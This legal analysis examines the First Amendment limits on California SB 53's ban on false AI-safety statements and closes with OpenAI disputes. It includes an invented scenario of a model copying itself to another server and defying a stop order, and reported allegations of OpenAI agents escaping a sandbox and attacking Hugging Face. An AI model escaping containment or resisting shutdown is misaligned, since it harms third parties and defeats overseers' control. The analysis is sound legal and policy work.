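The Illinois law raises the same constitutional problem as California's, but its audits could make fault easier to prove. Before the governor signed the bill, the law firm Akerman explained that, starting in 2028, auditors would get unredacted documents and report material deviations from the law's requirements. If an auditor tells a company that it skipped a test and the company keeps claiming to have run it, Illinois should have little trouble proving that the company knew its claim was false.

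### Who must prove good faith

Who has to prove that the exemption applies may matter more than how it is worded. The leading case on the burden of proof in libel is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Philadelphia Newspapers, Inc. v. Hepps* (1986). The *Philadelphia Inquirer* had reported that a chain of stores selling beer and snacks had links to organized crime. Maurice Hepps, the main owner of the company behind the chain, sued. Pennsylvania law presumed the articles false unless the newspaper proved them true.

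The Court held, five to four, that Hepps had to prove the articles false because they concerned a public matter. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor observed that the burden of proof decides cases in which nobody can establish the truth. She thought the Constitution required courts to put that burden on the plaintiff and let some false statements go unpunished, because putting it on the defendant would lead courts to punish some true ones.

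Stevens objected in dissent that this would let people make damaging accusations that nobody could disprove, for instance because someone had lost critical records. His objection is stronger for AI, because the developer usually controls the records. A company that kept no log of its tests could make its claims about them harder to challenge. California could punish poor recordkeeping without presuming that undocumented claims are false.

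Like *Milkovich*, *Hepps* left open whether its rule protects speakers outside the press. But O'Connor based the rule partly on an older principle that the government must justify restricting speech. Under SB 53, the Attorney General should therefore have to prove that a noncommercial statement was materially false or misleading. *Hepps* does not directly settle who must prove that the speaker lacked good faith.

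The text of SB 53 suggests that the developer must prove that its statement qualifies for the exemption. It prohibits certain statements and separately provides that the prohibition "does not apply" to those that meet the exemption. California courts generally expect a party that relies on a statutory exemption to prove that it applies, as the state's Supreme Court explained in *Simpson Strong-Tie v. Gore* (2010).

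The September Assembly committee analysis lends some support to both sides. It describes the amendment as "exempting" certain statements, which suggests a defense that the developer must prove. But it also says that "materially false or misleading statement" does not include a reasonable statement made in good faith. If that exclusion is part of the definition, the state must prove that it does not apply. The analysis does not mention the burden of proof, so a court probably should not put much weight on either phrase.

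The Constitution may override the usual rule about exemptions. In *Speiser v. Randall* (1958), California offered veterans a property tax exemption only if they could show that they did not advocate overthrowing the government by force. The US Supreme Court objected to making them prove that their speech was lawful. *Sullivan* similarly held that Alabama could not presume malice and leave the newspaper to disprove it. If the First Amendment requires recklessness for a noncommercial statement, the state must prove it, regardless of SB 53's wording on exemptions.

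The standard of proof matters too. Public officials and public figures who sue for libel must prove actual malice by clear and convincing evidence, the same standard Illinois had to meet in *Madigan*. If a judge thinks there is a 60% chance that an executive had serious doubts about a statement, California would win under the ordinary civil standard but lose under the stricter one. If there is no evidence either way, the party with the burden of proof loses.

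A court might split the burden of proof. The developer would first have to produce some evidence of good faith and reasonableness, such as emails in which staff checked the statement. California would then have to disprove either good faith or reasonableness. This would make sense for required documents because the developer has the evidence, and the state would still lose if the evidence were inconclusive.

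### When one part of a company knows

When the speaker is a company, a court has to decide whose knowledge counts. In *Sullivan*, the Court held that the *Times* having news stories in its files that contradicted the advertisement did not prove the newspaper knew of the errors. Someone responsible for publishing the advertisement had to have the required state of mind. The people who handled it had relied on its sponsors' good reputations and had been at most negligent.

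Some courts have been more willing to combine what different employees know. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a bank failed to report large cash withdrawals by a customer who presented several checks at once. The First Circuit let the jury combine what the bank's employees knew, reasoning that a company should not escape liability by dividing information among them. But that case concerned a duty to file reports. If courts did the same for public statements, they could treat almost any claim as a knowing falsehood when a document somewhere in the company contradicted it.

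Securities cases offer a compromise. In *Makor Issues & Rights v. Tellabs* (2008), Judge Richard Posner imagined that General Motors announced sales of one million SUVs in a year when it had sold none. A court could infer, without identifying the person, that someone senior knew the announcement was false. The Ninth Circuit discussed this example in *Glazer Capital v. Magistri* (2008), but required the investors in that case to show what the executive who made the statements knew. An AI company that denied a widely known disaster might resemble Posner's example, but one that overlooked a single test report would not.

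One disadvantage of requiring individual knowledge is that executives may prefer not to hear bad news. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the Supreme Court treated people as knowing a fact if they believed it was probably true and took deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. That standard could cover an executive who suspects that a test went badly and tells staff not to send the results, but not one who never thought to ask. The main practical benefit of a negligence standard is that it punishes the failure to ask.

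### Statement D, date by date

Suppose that in Statement D the chief executive tells a legislative committee, "We have never lost control of a model in testing." The following invented events, set in 2027, make the statement false. Assume everyone agrees that the March 3 event was a loss of control and was material.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 3 | During a test, a model copies itself to another server and runs for 40 minutes after two engineers order it to stop |
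| March 5 | The engineers file a report that calls this a loss of control |
| March 31 | The compliance office mentions the incident in a confidential risk summary for California's Office of Emergency Services |
| April 6 | A speechwriter reuses last year's testimony without consulting the engineers or the compliance office |
| April 9 | The chief executive, unaware of the incident, makes Statement D |
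| April 20 | The chief executive reads the engineers' report |
| May 4 | The chief executive repeats the statement at another hearing |

The chief executive's April 9 testimony was sincere but probably negligent. It was prepared testimony on a serious subject, and one call to the test team would have revealed the mistake. The March 31 summary makes the company look worse, because its compliance office had already considered the incident important enough to report to the state. But the executive did not suspect anything, and so did not speak recklessly or with knowledge of the error.

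Small changes to the events before the first hearing would change the result.

| What happened before April 9 | Strict liability | Negligence | Recklessness | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The monitoring software failed, and nobody yet knew of the incident | Liable | Not liable | Not liable | Not liable |
| Events took place as dated above | Liable | Liable | Not liable | Not liable |
| An aide mentioned a report of a runaway model, and the executive chose not to check | Liable | Liable | Liable | Not liable |
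| The executive had read the engineers' report | Liable | Liable | Liable | Liable |

SB 53's exemption would usually produce the results in the negligence column. If the events took place as dated, the company violated the clause on April 9. But because the executive was testifying about public policy, the First Amendment probably requires recklessness, and the company should have a good defense. California could overcome that defense if a court combined the engineers' knowledge with the executive's, but *Sullivan* suggests that courts should not do this. The answer might change if the head of compliance had approved the testimony after seeing the March 31 summary, because that person would share responsibility for the statement and would have known it was false.

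Reading the report on April 20 does not make the executive's earlier testimony a knowing lie. In *Sullivan*, the Court held that the newspaper's failure to retract did not show malice at the time of publication, though it left open whether such a failure ever could. SB 53's false-statement clause prohibits only statements, so it does not require a correction either. But the executive knows the claim is false when repeating it on May 4, so California can satisfy even the highest standard of fault for that statement.

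The burden of proof would matter if the facts were less clear. Suppose the engineers had emailed their report to the chief executive on March 12, and nobody could tell whether the executive had opened it before testifying. The email alone would not be enough if California had to prove recklessness by clear and convincing evidence. But if the company had to prove good faith, it might have only the executive's word to offer.

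## Selective coverage, chilled speech and narrower alternatives

If the First Amendment fully protects some of the statements SB 53 covers, such as an honest but careless risk estimate in an interview, California would have to justify the false-statement clause as a restriction on protected speech, in addition to proving the developer wrong. A developer would argue that the clause singles out certain speakers and a certain subject, discourages public debate, and gives officials too much power over science. It would also argue that a narrower law would work nearly as well.

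### One subject and a few speakers

Pharmacies sell records of what each doctor prescribes, and drug companies' sales representatives, called detailers, use reports based on those records to plan their pitches. Vermont barred the sale and use of the records for marketing without the doctor's consent, but let researchers and some others use them. The Supreme Court struck down the law in *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011). Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Sorrell v. IMS Health Inc* explains that the Court applied heightened scrutiny because the law disfavored both marketing and the detailers who did it. Corn-Revere (2011) concluded in *Supreme Court Invalidates Vermont Law Limiting Data Mining for Pharmaceutical “Detailing”* that a state may not restrict commercial speech on the theory that it is too persuasive.

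SB 53 is selective in the same two ways. It singles out catastrophic risk, and it applies only to companies that have trained frontier models. A politician, an advocacy group or a company with smaller models can make the same false statement without violating the clause.

California would answer with the U.S. Supreme Court's *R. A. V. v. City of St. Paul, Minnesota* (1992). The city had charged a teenager with burning a cross in a Black family's yard, under an ordinance against symbols that arouse anger on the basis of race, color, creed, religion or gender. Minnesota's courts had limited the ordinance to "fighting words", which the First Amendment does not protect. The Court still struck it down because it banned only the fighting words that concerned certain topics.

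Justice Antonin Scalia's opinion allowed an exception when a law singles out some speech within a punishable category for the same reason that the whole category is punishable. The federal government may therefore single out threats against the president, but it may not single out only those that mention his policy on aid to inner cities. Scalia also wrote that a state may regulate price advertising in one industry and not in others because it believes "the risk of fraud" is greater there.

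*Sorrell* quoted that passage and found it did not help Vermont, which had not claimed that detailing was false or misleading. Read together, the two cases allow a state to single out an industry because its customers are easy to deceive, but not because its salespeople are persuasive. For Statement A, the sales-page claim about biological weapons, California can argue that deception is a greater risk in frontier AI because outsiders cannot inspect the evidence.

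Scalia's exception applies only to speech that the state may already punish. If a court fully protects Statement C, the chief executive's risk estimate, California cannot use the exception to justify punishing it. In a footnote, Scalia also rejected the argument that a state may suppress particular ideas because only those ideas have caused trouble in the past.

Penalizing only some speakers raises a separate concern. In *Minneapolis Star v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983), the Court struck down a tax on paper and ink whose exemption left only 11 publishers owing anything in 1974. It worried that a state could use such a narrow tax to punish a few newspapers. SB 53's fines also fall on a small group, and the state's own expert working group gave an argument against how the law selects that group. Trade associations quoted the working group's warning about thresholds based on a developer's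 size in a letter reprinted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The working group had cited the Chinese company DeepSeek as proof that small companies can build influential and potentially risky models.

The legislature at least gave a neutral reason for its choice. The act's findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, say that the law should track the most advanced systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier," and that smaller companies may need regulation later. The Supreme Court accepted this kind of gradual approach in *Williams-Yulee v. Florida Bar* (2015), when it upheld Florida's ban on judicial candidates personally asking for campaign money even though the state let their committees ask. The Court said a state may deal with its most pressing concerns first,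 even under strict scrutiny.

### Reassurance and alarm

Suppose a developer falsely tells reporters that its model can design a new pathogen, hoping lawmakers will adopt a licensing rule that keeps out smaller rivals. The clause covers that statement just as it covers Statement A.

But in *R.A.V.* the Court also considered the ordinance's practical effect. It noted that people arguing for tolerance could use fighting words that their opponents could not, and objected to letting one side "fight freestyle" while the other had to follow boxing rules. A developer would make the same objection to SB 53, because in an argument between an AI company and an advocacy group, only the company risks a fine.

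California would reply that the clause distinguishes speakers by what they can check, not by what they believe. A frontier developer that warns of disaster must be as accurate as one that offers reassurance.

Enforcement could still be lopsided. An Attorney General may reasonably care more about false reassurance, which can get people killed, than about false alarms. A record of cases against companies that made reassuring statements would therefore not prove bias. An Attorney General friendlier to the industry might instead investigate the one company that keeps warning about its own models.

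Courts offer limited help against selective enforcement. In *Wayte v. United States* (1985), the government had prosecuted only men who said they had not registered for the draft or were reported by others. The Supreme Court upheld the policy because the men had not shown that the government chose them for their protest. A company can win if the motive is plain. Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton used a general deception law to investigate Media Matters, a group that had reported on extremist content on X. In 2025 the D.C. Circuit upheld an order blocking his demand for documents because it was probably retaliatory. The case also shows that officials can misuse even a law that covers every industry.

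### Testimony and lobbying

The First Amendment separately protects the right to petition the government. For testimony and lobbying, courts often rely on the *Noerr-Pennington* doctrine, which began with two antitrust cases. In *Noerr* (1961), the Supreme Court protected railroads' deceptive campaign for laws against truckers. In *United Mine Workers v. Pennington* (1965), it extended the protection to lobbying executive officials, after a union and large coal companies had urged the Secretary of Labor to set a minimum wage that would hurt smaller mines. The Court held in both cases that trying to win government action did not violate the antitrust laws, even if the purpose was to damage competitors.

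The Ninth Circuit has extended the doctrine beyond antitrust. In *Sosa v. DirecTV* (2006), it threw out a racketeering suit over letters demanding money from people the company accused of stealing its satellite signal. The court reasoned that judges should not read a statute to burden petitioning unless the statute clearly does so. The false-statement clause does not mention testimony or lobbying, so a court could read the word "statement" to exclude them.

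In *People ex rel. Gallegos v. Pacific Lumber* (2008), a California appeals court applied this protection to a timber company accused of giving state officials false landslide data to win permission for more logging. A district attorney had sued the company under the Unfair Competition Law. The court upheld the dismissal, relying on *Noerr-Pennington* and on a state-law privilege for statements in official proceedings, which also covers legislative proceedings. California would have to argue that SB 53, as a newer and more specific law, overrides the privilege.

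The doctrine does not protect a "sham", such as a series of baseless objections that a company files only to delay a rival's permit. This exception would rarely apply to a developer that truly wants a bill to fail. In *California Motor Transport v. Trucking Unlimited* (1972), the Supreme Court also said that misrepresentations "condoned in the political arena" are not immune when someone uses them in a court or a similar proceeding. A false test result would therefore be easier to punish if the developer gave it to an agency deciding on a permit than to a committee debating a bill.

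Petitioning the government does not excuse libel either. In *McDonald v. Smith* (1985), a man had written to President Reagan accusing a candidate for federal prosecutor of misconduct. The Court held that his letters deserved no more protection than other speech, so the candidate could win a libel suit if he proved malice. The case supports a fine for Statement D, the testimony that the company has never lost control of a model, if the witness knew it was false, but it gives California little support if the witness was merely careless.

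### Whether developers will say less

In a 2025 online forum discussion of the newly signed law, one participant argued that the clause gives AI companies a reason to avoid talking about catastrophic risk. Officials might consider any statement misleading, the participant reasoned, so a company's safest course in an interview or blog post is to say nothing. The participant thought the problem would be worse for companies whose views differed from prevailing opinion, and compared it to public debate about COVID-19.

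The person who had posted a summary of the law replied that SB 53 also requires companies to publish their frameworks and summaries of their risk assessments, so they cannot avoid the subject. The critic answered that companies still have an incentive to stay silent elsewhere. The poster largely accepted that point, but expected the penalty to do more good than harm as long as the required reports were detailed enough. Someone else said that companies already had reasons to avoid the subject.

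The critic is right about the incentive, though its size is uncertain. No study appears to have measured whether developers have said less since January 2026. The required reports also leave gaps. A smaller frontier developer need only publish basic facts such as a model's release date, languages and intended uses, although the act does not let the state fine it for false statements.

Models that a company uses internally but has not released are a bigger gap. Large developers send the state confidential summaries of the risks from these models. The Assembly committee observed that the most serious risks may emerge well before a model's release. Interviews, blog posts and research papers may be the public's main source of information about such a model, and SB 53 does nothing to offset the incentive to stay silent about it.

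The clause may also make the required documents vaguer. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) points out that the act sets no standards for what companies must promise. A company can therefore reduce its legal risk by promising less. For example, a developer that promises "appropriate testing" is less likely to make a false claim of compliance than one that promises a hundred named tests.

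### Mistakes in speech the state required

Punishing errors in a required report is easier to justify in one respect, because the developer cannot respond to the threat of a fine by withholding the report. The state also depends on these reports to oversee companies. The Assembly committee noted that system cards vary so much in detail that some models may look safer than others when they are not.

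Penalizing false or misleading statements in a large developer's summary of its risk assessments is harder to justify in one respect, because the law requires the summary. A chief executive, by contrast, can decline an interview. If the summary must include a forecast, the state is requiring the company to give an opinion and may then fine it if that opinion is unreasonable.

The Supreme Court's decision in *Bryson v. United States* (1969) helps California defend penalties for deliberate lies. Federal law had required union officers to swear that they were not Communists, and Bryson swore falsely. The Court upheld his conviction without deciding whether the government could constitutionally demand the oath. It reasoned that a person who objects to a question may refuse to answer or challenge the law, but may not knowingly lie. By that reasoning, a developer that invented test results could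 not escape a fine by later showing that California had no power to require the report.

*Bryson* did not involve an honest mistake. When the state requires a company to disclose facts, such as which tests it ran, a penalty for carelessness still seems fair because the company can check them. When the state requires a forecast, it should have to show that the company either did not believe the forecast or misdescribed how it reached that forecast.

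### Officials as judges of science

California has tried to regulate scientific claims before. AB 2098, passed in 2022, let the state discipline doctors who gave patients COVID-19 misinformation, defined partly as false information that contradicted "contemporary scientific consensus". In *Høeg v. Newsom* (2023), a federal judge found that definition too vague and blocked the law for the doctors who had sued. Another federal judge had refused to block it a month earlier. The legislature repealed the law before an appeals court settled the disagreement.

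SB 53 does not refer to consensus, and a prosecutor would have to prove that a particular statement was materially false or misleading. But an Attorney General who challenged Statement C would still need experts to testify that the real risk was higher than one in a thousand. Experts' estimates of AI risk differ by far more than that, and a company with an unpopular estimate would have good reason to fear the outcome.

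The usual alternative to penalizing false statements is counterspeech, which works only if other people have the facts. Alvarez's critics could find out whether he had won the Medal of Honor, but frontier AI companies hold much of the relevant technical expertise, as Ziosi and others note in the Carnegie report. Americans for Responsible Innovation says that SB 53 provides no way to verify that companies keep their commitments.

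The act's protections for employees who report violations, which the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* reviews, fill part of the gap. But late amendments removed contractors from those protections. The Assembly committee acknowledged that this leaves out auditors and red-teamers (outside experts who attack a model to look for dangerous behavior).

Developers have evidence that outsiders lack. This is a strong reason to punish them for false reports of what happened inside the company, but a weak reason to punish them for their conclusions about risk. Only the developer knows whether a model ran for 40 minutes after engineers ordered it to stop, but anyone can publish a rival estimate of the chance of catastrophe. If the developer discloses its tests accurately, other experts can dispute what the tests mean without the Attorney General's intervention.

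### The tailoring test, step by step

A court applying strict scrutiny would first examine the state's interest. Preventing mass deaths is a compelling interest, but the clause pursues it indirectly, by keeping false information from people who might act on it. California would do better to argue that preventing false statements helps prevent mass deaths than to rely on transparency alone. When it defended AB 2013, the training-data law, it cited "an important governmental interest" in transparency, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*. An important interest can satisfy intermediate scrutiny but not strict scrutiny.

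The state must also show that the problem is real. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to children, partly because the state had not proved that the games harmed them. California has better evidence of danger from AI. Ziosi and others report that models have exploited previously unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorized access to outside databases. But the state has less evidence that false statements are the problem. The legislature found that some developers' reports were inconsistent or insufficient, but its findings do not mention any false reports.

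The clause covers more than the state's interest justifies if it punishes a sincere witness or a researcher who made an avoidable mistake. It may also cover too little. Americans for Responsible Innovation observes that SB 53 does not require a company to reduce even a substantial catastrophic risk that it finds in a model already in use. A developer could ask why the state must punish careless statements about a risk that it does not require the company to reduce.

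In *Thompson v. Western States Medical Center* (2002), which struck down a ban on advertising certain custom-made drugs, the Court said that restricting speech must be a last resort. California could reply that the governor vetoed direct safety rules in SB 1047, and that such rules would burden companies more. That is a reasonable policy argument, but a political obstacle to regulating conduct does not usually excuse restricting protected speech.

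The last step is to compare the clause with less restrictive laws.

| Narrower law | What California could still punish | What it would give up |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing or reckless falsehoods only | Deliberate lies in any setting | Careless errors, and lies it cannot prove were deliberate |
| Required documents only | Statement B and false summaries sent to the state | Statements A, C, D and E |
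| Correction first, with a fine for refusing | Falsehoods that a company will not correct | Most of the deterrent against a one-time lie |
| General deception laws only | Statement A and probably Statement B | Most noncommercial statements |

A law limited to knowing or reckless falsehoods is the hardest alternative for California to rebut, because it would still reach the worst versions of all five statements. The state would have to explain why it also needs to punish honest but careless statements in a policy debate. It could argue that executives might avoid learning bad news, but requiring them to receive test reports could address that problem. The campaign-lie cases show that a knowledge requirement does not always save a law on political speech, but it would be more likely to save one that covered only facts about the developer's own tests and incidents.

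Limiting the clause to required documents would avoid most problems with interviews, science and lobbying. But a developer could then publish an accurate system card and lie about it on its sales page. General deception laws would cover that lie, so California could combine them with the narrower clause.

Corrections work best for innocent errors. The trade associations proposed giving companies at least 60 days to fix a violation, which would let a company make a false claim when it launches a model and retract it after most customers have chosen. Litigation could delay a correction much longer. In 2006, Judge Kessler ordered the tobacco companies to publish corrective statements, and the first newspaper and television versions appeared in 2017. An order to "correct" Statement C would also raise a new First Amendment problem, because the state would be making an executive endorse the state's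 estimate.

SB 53 leaves general deception laws in place, and these can produce large total penalties even though the maximum per violation is modest. California's Unfair Competition Law allows up to $2,500 per violation, but a court may count each misleading communication as a separate violation. In 2022 a state appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson under that law and the False Advertising Law for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants.

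The difficulty for California is that the clause adds little to existing state law for Statement A and much more for Statements C, D and E, where the First Amendment protects the speaker most. Its most useful and defensible additions cover system cards and confidential risk summaries, which fall between those two groups. If a court applied strict scrutiny to the clause's penalties for honest mistakes in interviews, testimony and research, it would probably find them unconstitutional.

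### Saving part of the clause

A developer that asked a court to strike down the whole clause before any enforcement would face a demanding test. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court sent two challenges to social media laws back to the lower courts because those courts had not considered the laws' full range of applications. A court must decide whether a law's unconstitutional applications are substantial compared with its constitutional ones. For SB 53, it would have to weigh the clause's application to sales pages, system cards and confidential filings against its application to interviews, testimony and papers. A developer that challenged only the fine it faced, or the clause's application to a particular statement it planned to make, would have an easier case.

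A narrow reading could remove many of the doubtful applications. A court could exclude lobbying and legislative testimony, as *Sosa* suggests, and require recklessness for other noncommercial statements. It could also treat a forecast as misleading only if it misstates the company's own beliefs or evidence.

If a court could not narrow the clause, it would have to consider severing the invalid part. Under *California Redevelopment Association v. Matosantos* (2011), what remains must make grammatical sense, work on its own, and be something the legislature would have adopted by itself. The clause's two prohibitions are easy to separate. If the court struck the prohibition on catastrophic risk statements, the one on statements about compliance with a company's framework would remain, so California could still punish Statement B. It could punish Statement A only under its general deception laws.

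The clause never mentions interviews, so a court could not exclude them by striking words. But the act's severability section also preserves valid "applications", so a court could forbid fines for protected interviews and leave the text unchanged. Federal courts often prefer such limited orders.

Even if a court struck down the entire clause, California might still be able to penalize lies in required reports. The penalty section also applies to a large developer that fails to publish "a compliant document". A system card that reports passing results for tests the model failed does not really provide the summary of results that SB 53 requires, so the state could argue that the company never published a compliant document.

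The legislature could rewrite the clause, which would give developers clearer guidance than a court could. It could keep the present ban and the good-faith exemption for factual claims in marketing and required documents. Elsewhere, it could ban only knowing or reckless falsehoods about a developer's own tests, incidents and safeguards, and make the state prove every element. A chief executive could then give any estimate of catastrophic risk, but could not falsely claim that the company's researchers had reached it.

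## The first disputes over what OpenAI said about safety

The first public accusation that a company had violated SB 53 appears to have come about five weeks after the act took effect. On February 5, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, said OpenAI had released it without safeguards that the company's own rules required. Florida sued OpenAI over its safety claims in June, and California sued in November. No court has yet decided whether any of the disputed statements was false.

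### GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets the company's rules for models that could cause severe harm. If a model reaches the "High" threshold in an area such as cybersecurity, OpenAI promises not to release it until the risks are "sufficiently minimized". OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) said the model was the first release the company was treating as High in cybersecurity, "activating the associated safeguards". OpenAI called the rating a precaution because it was not certain the model had reached the threshold. Chief executive Sam Altman was less guarded on X, calling the model "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity" (Fortune, 2026).

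The parties disagree about which safeguards a High rating requires. Some safeguards stop customers from misusing a model, while others guard against misalignment, which here means a model that deceives its developer, hides its abilities or sabotages safety research. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported the Midas Project's claim that OpenAI did not appear to have put the misalignment safeguards in place.

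OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that the system card had clarified it. The company reads the framework as requiring the extra safeguards only when a model combines high cybersecurity risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. A spokesperson said that GPT-5.3-Codex "did not demonstrate" this ability in proxy evaluations and that internal experts agreed. OpenAI has acknowledged that it has no definitive test for long-range autonomy.

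Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the wording "doesn't look ambiguous to me" and that OpenAI should have updated its framework before the release. The Midas Project added that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, because a less advanced predecessor already led benchmarks for autonomous work.

Some outside evidence supports each reading. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, listed misalignment safeguards among the consequences of a High cybersecurity rating, but with the qualifier "probably", so its writer leaned toward the Midas Project's interpretation without being sure of it. The commentary also tied those safeguards to large-scale use inside OpenAI rather than to public release, so the answer may depend partly on how widely OpenAI's staff used the model.

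OpenAI has admitted that its wording was unclear, but not that it broke its rules. In February, California's Attorney General would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no enforcement action over the release has become public.

California would also have to establish which document counts as OpenAI's frontier AI framework under SB 53. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is separate from its Preparedness Framework, and its threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses closely resembles the act's. If OpenAI adopted the *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with SB 53, a false claim about following the Preparedness Framework might not violate the prohibition on misstating compliance. It could still violate the other prohibition, which covers statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk.

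### Who interprets a standard that the speaker wrote?

OpenAI wrote the framework, decided whether it had complied and then described its compliance to the public. If a court always accepted the developer's interpretation, a company could pick whichever reading matched what it had done. But a court that always chose the strictest reading could fine a company for failing to anticipate how a critic would later interpret the text.

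Courts can avoid both results by treating falsity and fault separately. Whether a compliance claim is false should depend on what a reasonable reader would take the framework to require, not on what its drafters meant. In contract cases, courts often go further and resolve an ambiguity against the party that wrote the document, because that party could have been clearer. But a framework is not a contract, and imposing a fine under this rule would come close to punishing bad drafting as if it were a lie.

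The Supreme Court has been lenient about fault when speakers adopt one of several plausible readings of a document. *Time* magazine described an accusation of police brutality in a federal commission's report without mentioning that it was only an accusation. In *Time, Inc. v. Pape* (1971), the Court held that this omission did not show actual malice, because the magazine had chosen a rational interpretation of a source that "bristled with ambiguities".

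That leniency has a limit. In *United States ex rel. Schutte v. SuperValu* (2023), whistleblowers accused pharmacies of overcharging government health programs that required them to report their "usual and customary" prices. The pharmacies allegedly reported their retail prices, even though many customers paid less. They argued that the phrase was ambiguous and their interpretation reasonable. The Court unanimously held that their knowledge depended on what they believed when they submitted the claims, not on an interpretation they might have come up with afterward.

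A statement based on an arguable reading of a standard can therefore be false if most readers would understand the standard differently. But a developer that honestly held a reasonable reading when it made the statement should qualify for SB 53's good-faith exemption.

OpenAI has a further defense in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, because it published its interpretation in the system card. Someone who read the whole card would know that OpenAI did not consider the misalignment safeguards necessary, so it is hard to call the card misleading, even if the interpretation was wrong. Customers who saw only the product documentation had less information. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* says that a High rating "requires additional safeguards", then describes training the model to refuse malicious requests and monitoring for suspicious activity. A customer could assume from that passage that OpenAI had put every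 required safeguard in place.

Disclosing an interpretation does not excuse a breach of the framework. SB 53 separately requires a large developer to follow its framework, and a fine for releasing a model without a promised safeguard punishes conduct, so the developer has a much weaker First Amendment defense. Calvin's objection also has a basis in the act, because if OpenAI's clarification really changed the framework, the company had 30 days to publish the modified version and justify the change.

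### Statement B with an ambiguous framework

Suppose a company's framework requires ten tests for every new model and five additional tests for signs of sabotage in "high-risk cybersecurity and autonomous models". That phrase could cover models with either feature or only models with both. The company's new model is high-risk in cybersecurity but shows little autonomy. The company runs only the first ten tests and publishes Statement B: "Before release we completed every safeguard test our framework requires."

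| What the evidence shows | Is Statement B false or misleading? | Does the exemption apply? |
|---|---|---|
| The company had always read the rule to mean "both", and the system card explained this | Probably not | It does not need to |
| The company had always read it to mean "both", but the card did not mention it | Possibly, because many readers would assume it ran 15 tests | Probably |
| Staff had concluded before release that the model needed 15 tests, and lawyers found the other reading later | Yes, if readers would expect 15 tests | No, because the company did not believe the statement |
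| Other parts of the framework make clear that "either" is meant, and the company missed them | Yes | Probably not, because the mistake was unreasonable |
| The company ran only nine of the ten tests that every model needs | Yes, on any reading | Only if it had good reason to think it had run ten |

The missing sabotage tests would be material in most of these cases, since their results could change whether a customer relies on the model. The third case is the strongest for California because an internal email could prove that the company did not believe its own claim. That proof would probably be enough even if a court required knowledge or recklessness.

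The second case is the most difficult. Its outcome may depend on who must prove good faith, since the company may have no record of when it adopted its interpretation. A court should also be more reluctant to fine a company for misinterpreting an unclear rule than for miscounting its tests, because staff can check a count but may not be able to determine what the rule means.

The company could avoid most of this risk, and show critics exactly what to dispute, by writing, "We completed the ten tests we consider mandatory for this model, and did not run the five sabotage tests."

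### California's suit

In July 2026, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on November 16. His announcement of the suit, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), accused the company of having "misled and endangered the public".

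The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* describes several of OpenAI's assurances as misleading. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026) adds a detail about the monitoring claim.

| Assurance, as California describes it | What California says contradicts it |
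|---|---|
| OpenAI ran its experimental tests "under strict control and with constant oversight" | For weeks OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that agents had escaped, and it learned of the attack from Hugging Face days later |
| It monitored its models robustly | It did not set up the continuous monitoring that its Preparedness Framework called for |
| It tested models in environments secure enough to contain them | Agents escaped repeatedly, and some broke into OpenAI's own systems |
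| It used appropriate safeguards throughout development | It removed protections from experimental models, broke its internal policies and continued despite evidence that its defenses were inadequate |

These are mostly the state's paraphrases. To win on any of them, California would have to prove what OpenAI actually wrote, when and for whom. Similar sentences could lead to different results if one was on a page for business customers and the other was in a blog post about research.

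OpenAI itself disclosed in July that its models had carried out the attack. It also said it had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from hacking, so that it could measure their full ability, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. California further alleges that OpenAI "recently admitted" to the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. This remains the state's account of an admission until OpenAI confirms the figure or the state produces the document. The figure's significance also depends on what OpenAI counted as a loss of control and how many tests it ran. A claim of "strict control" would be much harder to defend if 80 incidents occurred in a thousand tests than if they occurred in ten million.

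Independent findings cover less than California needs to prove. Researchers at two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, investigated how the agents behaved. But Mission Local reports that they looked at only 18 days, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May, and that they agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked. It is therefore still unclear whether OpenAI monitored its tests as it had claimed, and the answer probably depends on internal records. California says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

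OpenAI's formal response was not yet due in early December, because California gives defendants 30 days to respond after they receive a complaint. The complaint appears to be the only substantial filing so far. When the attack became public, OpenAI called it "an unprecedented incident" and promised a technical report after a review with outside advisers (Nolan, *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...*, 2026). Bonta repeated the accusations in a newsletter on November 22, writing that OpenAI had "disregarded red flags" (The News International, *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026).

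The attack also revived the argument about GPT-5.3-Codex. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, pointed out that the models that attacked Hugging Face had worked alone for days, so OpenAI could no longer excuse missing safeguards by saying its models lacked long-range autonomy. That fairly challenges what OpenAI did in July, but it does not show that the company's February statement was false, because the attack involved newer models.

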